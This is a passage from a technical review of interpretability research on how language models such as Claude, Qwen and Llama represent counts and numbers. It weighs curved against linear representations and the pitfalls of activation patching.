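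The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Wu and colleagues also expect such directions to be common in MLP layers. When they repeated the name experiment, they reached about 70 percent accuracy in the residual stream and 4 percent in the MLP, close to the original results. Both groups think distributed alignment search can find real structure.

They differ mainly over what a successful patch should explain. A patch through a dormant pathway shows something the network could do, and Wu and colleagues would find a well-supported case interesting for that reason. But a geometric hypothesis describes the activations a network actually produces, so success through a dormant pathway is not evidence that the network represents the concept along the patched line.

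### When a part has more effect than the whole

The MLP direction also had a much larger effect than the whole activation that contains it. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) explain in *Whose Effect Is It?* that, for small changes, the effects of patching perpendicular parts add up to the effect of patching the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has the opposite effect. If the effects still roughly add up for changes as large as those in layer 8, the rest would have to contribute about −55 points to bring the total from 46.7 down to −8.

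In the three-unit network, the effects of the separate patches add up exactly to the effect of replacing the whole activation. Patching the first unit changes the output by x′ − x, patching along (0, 1, 1)/√2 does the same, and patching along (0, −1, 1)/√2 changes it by x − x′, for a total of x′ − x.

Tanyel and Ayvaz found that distributed alignment search often produces such excesses because its usual training objective rewards larger effects without limit. Most of the excess disappeared when they changed only this objective, to target the effect the network itself produces. The usual objective may also have inflated the more trustworthy residual-stream result, where the trained direction scored 140.7 percent and the whole activation scored 123.6 percent. The direction that most affects the Name Mover heads' attention was not trained to maximize the patch's effect, and it scored 111.5 percent.

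Researchers can compare patching a trained direction with patching the whole activation, which requires no training. A larger effect from patching the direction does not mean that the direction isolates the concept better.

### Keeping patches within the normal range

Copying a whole activation inserts one that the network computed on a real input, while copying a single direction creates a mixture that may match no activation any input produces. In the three-unit network, the third unit is always 0 in ordinary runs but is 2 in the patched activation (1, 3, 2). Checking the length would not reveal this, because the patched activation's length is 3.7, which lies between the two originals' lengths of 1.4 and 7.1.

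In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) compared collections of patched and natural activations. One of their measures was the earth mover's distance, which is roughly how far the points of one collection would have to move to match the other. Distributed alignment search, sparse autoencoders and adding the average difference between two conditions all produced activations that were further from the natural ones than collections of natural activations were from each other.

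The shape of a representation affects how easily a patch moves an activation off it. Grant and colleagues prove that swapping individual coordinates between activations always gives a point in the same set only if the set contains every combination of its coordinate values. A circle of radius 1 does not, since taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the center. Swapping the whole plane of the weekday circle would keep the day on the circle, but swapping one axis at a time, which could help reveal the axes a network uses, would not. Patching in a fitted helix raises a related concern because the fitted points only approximate natural activations.

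Moving an activation outside its normal range is sometimes harmless, for example when later layers ignore the difference. Grant and colleagues call the move "pernicious" when it activates a hidden pathway. They built a network in which adding the average difference between classes A and B to a B activation changed the answer to A. In one of two cases, this happened only through a unit that is inactive on every natural example.

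They then moved the patched activation to the nearest mixture of natural A activations, and the effect disappeared. They take this as confirmation that the effect came from leaving the normal range. But it follows from their numbers that the same correction also removes the effect in the other case, where the patch used only an ordinary unit. The disappearance of an effect after this correction therefore doesn't prove that the effect depended on a hidden pathway.

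To keep patches closer to natural activations, Grant and colleagues trained alignments to produce patches near the average of natural activations with the intended values. On an artificial task, this reduced the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99 percent. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, adding a small penalty for the distance also reduced it without lowering accuracy. But they warn that patches closer to the normal range may still activate a hidden pathway.

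*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) looks for subspaces that are nearly independent of one another, rather than those with the largest patching effect. If two subspaces vary independently, a new combination of their values is less likely to be abnormal. The misleading direction in the three-unit network is far from independent, because its value determines the rest of the activation.

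Automatic warnings are harder to design. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) measures a patched activation's distance from the average, scaled by how much natural activations vary in each direction. It flags distances above 2 and labels a flagged patch pernicious if its effect is at least 10 percent of the original difference. A cutoff of 2 is reasonable in one dimension, but if activations follow a normal distribution in 768 dimensions, an ordinary one has a distance of about 28, so the library would flag almost everything. The effect-size rule also can't distinguish a hidden pathway from a normal one, because a successful patch through either would have a large effect.

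Even a patch within the normal range measures a component's effect in only one setting. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) tested whether a Name Mover head's effect changes when an S-Inhibition head that feeds it also changes. In the median run, the effect changed by 2.62 percent of its typical size, and a repeat on 24 new prompts met the size limits they had set in advance. They still consider the result exploratory because they could not settle how it compares with the results for control heads.

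## Comparing numbers and counting characters: curve or straight line

Two studies of how language models compare quantities seem to contradict each other. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku uses a curve to represent its position in a line of text, and rotates the curve to detect when the line is nearly full. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, found that the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also represents numbers on a curve, but mostly uses one direction per number to pick the larger of two.

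### Counting characters on a curve

Many texts that language models train on, such as old emails and source code, have lines of limited width. To predict where a line ends, a model has to count the characters since the last line break, estimate the width limit from earlier lines, and check whether the next word fits. Gurnee and colleagues studied this with prose wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters.

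Comparing the accuracy of a linear probe with that of a probe that didn't assume a line would not have revealed the curve. The linear probe predicted the character count from activations after layer 1 with an R-squared of 0.985, which looks like strong evidence for a straight line. Its typical error was four or five characters. The other probe, which treated the 150 counts as separate categories, had a typical error of five characters.

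The curve appeared when they averaged the layer 2 activations for each count and ran PCA on the 150 averages. If the averages had lain on a straight line, one component would have captured all their variance. It took six components to capture 95 percent, and in those six dimensions the averages formed a twisting curve that looked like a helix in the first three.

Removing these dimensions substantially worsened Claude's predictions only when the next token was a line break. The researchers also replaced the average for 42 in a 42-character line with the averages for other counts, which changed whether Claude predicted a line break. Both tests show that Claude uses the six-dimensional subspace. They are weaker evidence that it uses the curve, because later layers might use only one direction in that subspace.

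The attention heads provide better evidence. Some heads, which Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, compare the current count with the line width stored at an earlier line break. The researchers passed the probe vectors for counts and widths through the weights that one of these heads uses to compare them. Each count then lined up best with a slightly larger width, but this did not happen with a random head from the same layer.

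A circle shows why a curve is useful here. Suppose that count i and width k sit at the angles wi and wk on the same circle. If a head rotates the counts forward by five characters, its attention score is

cos w(i + 5 − k)

For any width, this score is highest when exactly five characters remain. A single boundary head can give similar outputs for different distances, such as 5 and 17 characters remaining. Claude has several boundary heads with different offsets, and their combined output separates the distances.

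A straight line could support this comparison, although its score would rise steadily with the count instead of peaking at a chosen distance. Gurnee and colleagues argue that a one-dimensional code could not, because a head could only multiply the two values. At a count of 45, the product is 2,250 for a width of 50 and 4,500 for a width of 100, so a high score would not mean that the line of text is nearly full. But this argument leaves out the parts of an activation that stay constant. If the head compares (i, 1) with (1, −k), where i is the count and k is the width, the score is i − k, which reaches zero exactly at the limit.

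They also argue that keeping 150 counts far enough apart on a line to distinguish them precisely would require some very long activations. This is a problem because transformers repeatedly rescale activations to a standard length. A curve can keep neighboring counts apart without making any activation much longer than the others.

The last step of the task needs much less curvature. About 90 percent of the way through the network, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces, and each forms only a moderately curved line. When the researchers added the averages for the two quantities, a flat boundary separated the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. On real text, scores based on this boundary ranked a position that needed a line break above one that didn't 91 percent of the time. Claude can therefore depend on a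 curve at one stage of a task and on a nearly straight arrangement at another.

### Ten features or one curve

Gurnee and colleagues also described the count using ten features instead of a curve. They found these features by training a model similar to a sparse autoencoder. Each feature responds to a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65. The ranges overlap, so two or three features are usually active at once, and their relative strengths indicate the count.

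Adding up the active features closely reproduces the 150 averages, with slight kinks near the feature vectors. Gurnee and colleagues therefore regard the features and the curve as two descriptions of the same object. The features divide the curve into overlapping pieces, and the curve shows how the pieces fit together. The descriptions differ because a smooth curve has no kinks, but the differences are small compared with Claude's error of about five characters.

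*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* prefers the curve for this task because it gives a simpler description. A boundary head can be described as a single rotation of the curve, while describing it with features takes a long table of interactions between count features and width features. The paper calls the extra work of understanding the longer description a "complexity tax".

*The World Inside Neural Networks*, an overview by the interpretability company Goodfire, gives a more extreme example. It describes a curve of words arranged by how closely they rhyme with "-ore". The 23 features that reconstruct the curve have labels such as "Words beginning with 'Hor'" and "Words or names containing the substring 'or'", which do not make the rhyme obvious.

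Features can still be the better place to start. Gurnee and colleagues first tried one-dimensional probes and patching but made little progress, partly because they were looking for the wrong quantities. From the features, they learned that Claude represents the current count and the line width separately, and where it represents each. Claude's weights are not public, but Sinii and Balagansky (2026), in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, have since found helical versions of the curve in open models.

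### One direction per number

Hindupur and colleagues gave Qwen prompts that ended with text like "The maximum of 12 and 61 is". Qwen answers correctly for every pair of different two-digit numbers. They recorded its activations for 1,000 random pairs, each in both orders, which gave 2,000 ordered pairs. The two numbers in each pair began with different digits because Qwen writes one digit at a time, and this way the first digit identifies its answer.

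At layer 13, the activations for the first number form a curve when plotted along the first and third principal components. The researchers also used distributed alignment search to find a single direction, u, along which the activation keeps moving the same way as the number increases. The steps get smaller for larger numbers, roughly as on a logarithmic scale. Hindupur and colleagues call this representation linear because it needs only one direction, even though the steps are unequal.

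To test u, they took a prompt with 12 and 61, where the right answer is 61, and replaced its component along u with the one from a prompt with 99 and 61. Qwen then answered 12. The patch had made it treat the first number as the larger one without changing the number itself. This worked in 94.0 percent of 400 test cases.

An attention head in layer 14, also numbered 14, then copies information about the first number to the position of the second. It attends to the first number whatever its value. At the second number's position, the two numbers have nearly perpendicular directions, v₁ and v₂, and the activation contains their sum:

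x = v₁f₁(y₁) + v₂f₂(y₂)

Here y₁ and y₂ are the two numbers, and f₁ and f₂ give the distance along each direction. Every pair is therefore a point in the same plane, and a straight line separates the pairs where the first number is larger from those where the second is.

The table shows how often each patch made Qwen name the intended number, judged by its first digit. The two columns cover cases where the prompts differed in the first number and cases where they differed in the second:

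| What they patched at the second number's position | First number differs | Second number differs |
|---|---|---|
| v₁, in the copying head's output | 46.0% | 0% |
| v₂ | 0% | 79.0% |
| v₁ and v₂ separately | 67.5% | 88.5% |
| The plane they share | 81.0% | 94.8% |
| Whole activation in layer 14 | 82.5% | 98.5% |

The plane has two dimensions out of 3,584, yet patching it worked almost as well as patching the whole activation. Patching the plane also isolated the information the comparison needs. When the second number was 70 in one prompt and 33 in the other, copying the whole activation made Qwen answer 30, because the patch also copied the final zero. When the second number differed between prompts, patching the plane gave the correct two-digit answer 94.0 percent of the time, compared with 11.5 percent for the whole activation.

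The result for u is less secure than its 94.0 percent success rate makes it look, because copying the whole layer 13 activation at the first number, which includes the same change along u, worked only 7.2 percent of the time. Like the MLP direction in GPT-2 small, u may therefore work through a pathway the network doesn't normally use. The plane doesn't have this problem, since it never outperformed the whole activation on the first digit.

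Information about the first number also travels by routes other than the copying head. Patching v₁ worked 46.0 percent of the time in that head's output and 71.0 percent of the time after all the heads had added their outputs.

To find out what happens after the plane, the researchers patched it again while freezing 12 neurons at the values they had without the patch. Six were in the MLP of layer 14 and six in that of layer 15, out of 37,888 in the two layers. Freezing them significantly reduced the patch's success, which suggests that the patch works at least partly through these neurons.

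In ordinary runs, without a patch, the layer 14 neurons respond to limited ranges, for example when the two numbers are close together. The layer 15 neurons combine these responses and indicate which number is larger across the full range. This makes it less likely that the patch works by activating a normally inactive pathway. The neurons' responses also show that the comparison is not linear, although it starts from one direction per number.

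With three numbers, Qwen seems to check at each one whether it is the largest so far, again using one direction per number. The evidence is weaker because patches rarely changed the answer, so the researchers measured smaller shifts in the logits. They claim only that changing these directions is enough to change Qwen's choice, not that the directions are necessary for it.

### Structure that is present and structure that a task uses

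Suppose a network represents the number v at the point

(v/50, cos(2πv/10), sin(2πv/10))

These points form a helix, and PCA or a probe would find it whatever the network was doing with the numbers. The network needs only the first coordinate to pick the larger of two numbers, and only the other two to find a number's last digit.

Researchers can establish by observation that a network's activations have a particular structure, but they need an intervention to show that the network's output on a task depends on it. A claim such as "Qwen represents numbers on a curve" therefore doesn't fully explain the model's behavior. Hindupur and colleagues make a narrower claim about two-digit comparison in one model, and they say that other tasks, such as addition, may use more of the curve, as the patching results for GPT-J suggest.

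If survey models are compared by the outcomes they predict, as Barrett proposes, the choice between them also depends on the purpose. Two models of anxiety might predict equally well who will seek treatment but differ in how well they predict who will recover.

The distinction may explain why the results for Claude and Qwen differ. Choosing the larger of two numbers requires only their order, while a boundary head has to respond at a particular distance from the limit, whatever the line width. But the studies also used different models, and Qwen's numbers appear in the prompt while Claude has to work out its counts. Testing both tasks in one model would show how much of the difference comes from the task.

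A structure can also become more important during training. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* followed a small transformer as it learned to predict line breaks. Removing the subspace for the character count had no effect early in training, but did increasing damage as the curve formed. A single test could therefore have found the subspace important or unimportant, depending on when it was run.

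### Steering along the curve or straight across

The curve and the straight line make different predictions about what happens between two values. Wurgaft and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as "What day is four days after Monday?" They moved the activation in 50 steps from the average for one answer to the average for another, along either the fitted curve or a straight line.

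On a circle of seven days, the straight path from Monday to Thursday passes close to the center. Its midpoint is 0.81 radii from both Tuesday and Wednesday and 1.22 radii from the farthest day, Saturday, so it does not clearly represent any day. If the days lay on a straight line, the same path would pass through Tuesday and Wednesday.

Probability also shifted in order from one value to the next along the curves for months, letters and ages, as it had for weekdays. On the straight path, it jumped between values that were not neighbors, and unrelated tokens sometimes became more likely than any single day or month.

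The researchers also fitted a curve to the model's ordinary output probabilities and measured how far each path's outputs strayed from it. Then they ran the test in reverse. They chose a path along the curve of outputs, had an optimizer search for activations that would produce it, and checked how closely those activations followed the activation curve:

| Task | Distance from ordinary outputs, curved path | Distance from ordinary outputs, straight path | R-squared with activation curve, optimized path | R-squared with activation curve, straight path |
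|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

Outputs strayed about 2.8 times as far on the straight path as on the curved one. This favors a curved arrangement of the values over a straight one, but it is weaker evidence that the curve is smooth. The curved path passes through the average for every intermediate value, and those averages come from ordinary runs, so a chain of straight segments through the same averages would have most of the same advantage.

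The reverse test is stronger because the optimizer had a target only for the outputs, not for the shape of the activations. But in the case of ages, the path it found matched the curve only moderately. The R-squared also measures only the dimensions the curve spans, so a path could depart from the curve in other dimensions without lowering the R-squared.

The same contrast appeared in a small network that predicts video frames of a car in a valley. Steering along the curve moved the car smoothly uphill in the predicted images, while steering along the straight line made it blur and then jump to its destination. These images are better evidence than the probabilities the researchers calculated for the car's position, because those probabilities were based on how far the activations were from the averages used to fit the curve.

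This is consistent with the results for Qwen, because the two experiments tested different kinds of straight line. Hindupur and colleagues changed one direction and left the rest of the activation alone, while Wurgaft and colleagues followed a straight path that changed everything that differed between two averages.

On the helix from the previous example, the straight path from 20 to 70 has its midpoint at (0.9, 1, 0), while the curve represents 45 at (0.9, −1, 0). Both points have the first coordinate of 45, so a comparison with 50 that used only that coordinate would correctly find both smaller. Reading the last digit would give 5 on the curve and 0 on the straight path. If Qwen compares numbers mainly along one direction, steering its first number along either path should change its answer at about the same point. If it uses the whole curve, the two paths should give different results.

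### Training a model toward a chosen shape

Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, tested rival shapes by training a model's activations to form them. They added a small set of trainable weights to Llama-3.1-8B and froze the original weights. The training objective depended only on the positions of activations in a few chosen dimensions, not on the model's answers.

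For line breaks, they trained the layer 5 activations toward an ideal helix, using lines of up to 150 characters. The R-squared between the activations and the helix rose from 0.69 to 0.93. On lines of up to 300 characters, the average distance between the model's line breaks and the correct width fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3.

They also worked with questions such as "What month is four months after June?", for which Feucht and colleagues had found that Llama uses base-10 addition. Here the targets were circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 20, for both the starting month's number and the number of months to add. The table compares these ideal shapes with other targets:

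| Training target | Line-break error, in characters | Accuracy on months |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 13.5 | 36.3% |
| Ideal helix or circles | 7.3 | 73.3% |
| The numerical value itself, read by a linear probe | 7.9 | 45.9% |
| Evenly spaced points on a straight line | 8.4 | 60.5% |
| The model's own averages, spread farther apart | 9.0 | 61.9% |
| Ideal helix or circles in random dimensions | 10.6 | 28.4% |
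| Correct answers (ordinary fine-tuning) | 4.6 | 71.9% |

The helix has only a small advantage for line breaks. Training the count probe to give the right value achieved 90 percent of the helix's improvement, and the straight line achieved 82 percent. Most of the improvement therefore came from making the count clearer, regardless of its shape.

The evidence for circles is stronger for months, where the straight line achieved only 65 percent of the circles' improvement. The circles had the advantage of 14 supervised dimensions, compared with two for the line. But training only the period-2 (odd or even) component, which has two dimensions, still gave 63.0 percent accuracy. This suggests that periodic targets help for reasons other than their number of dimensions.

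The table also reports the best settings for each method. When Todd and colleagues instead chose settings by accuracy on one held-out range of sums, the circles and ordinary fine-tuning both scored 62.8 percent overall.

Better behavior after this training does not show that the model uses the target shape. When Todd and colleagues copied only the helix coordinates from the trained model into the original one, the line-break error fell from 13.5 to 12.9 characters, a tenth of the full improvement. Copying only the circles raised accuracy on months from 36.3 to 37.3 percent.

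In the months case, the researchers could trace most of the missing improvement to the 16 directions in which the trained and original activations differed most at layer 18. Copying those directions raised accuracy to 68.9 percent. They mainly carried the sum of the two numbers, which the researchers had not trained directly. Clearer inputs had apparently led the model to compute a clearer sum outside the circles.

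Ordinary fine-tuning produced the lowest line-break error but raised the fit to the helix only from 0.69 to 0.73, so a low error did not require a much better helix. "Helix" is also not a very specific description of the curve in this experiment. The ideal helix takes 155 characters to complete a turn, so the counts used in training cover less than one full turn. Beyond 150 characters, the model's own curve does not make a second turn in the three supervised dimensions. Over counts from 20 to 300, the R-squared of the helix fit was only 0.18 before training and 0.34 after.

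Todd and colleagues also removed dimensions from the original model. Without the three dimensions they had used for the helix, the model did almost as well on lines of up to 150 characters but worse on longer ones. Removing the three largest principal components of the count averages instead raised its error at a width of 150 from 7.6 to 22.5 characters. Yet training toward an ideal helix in those three components barely helped, with an error of 13.2. The dimensions that worked best for training were therefore not the ones the original model depended on most.
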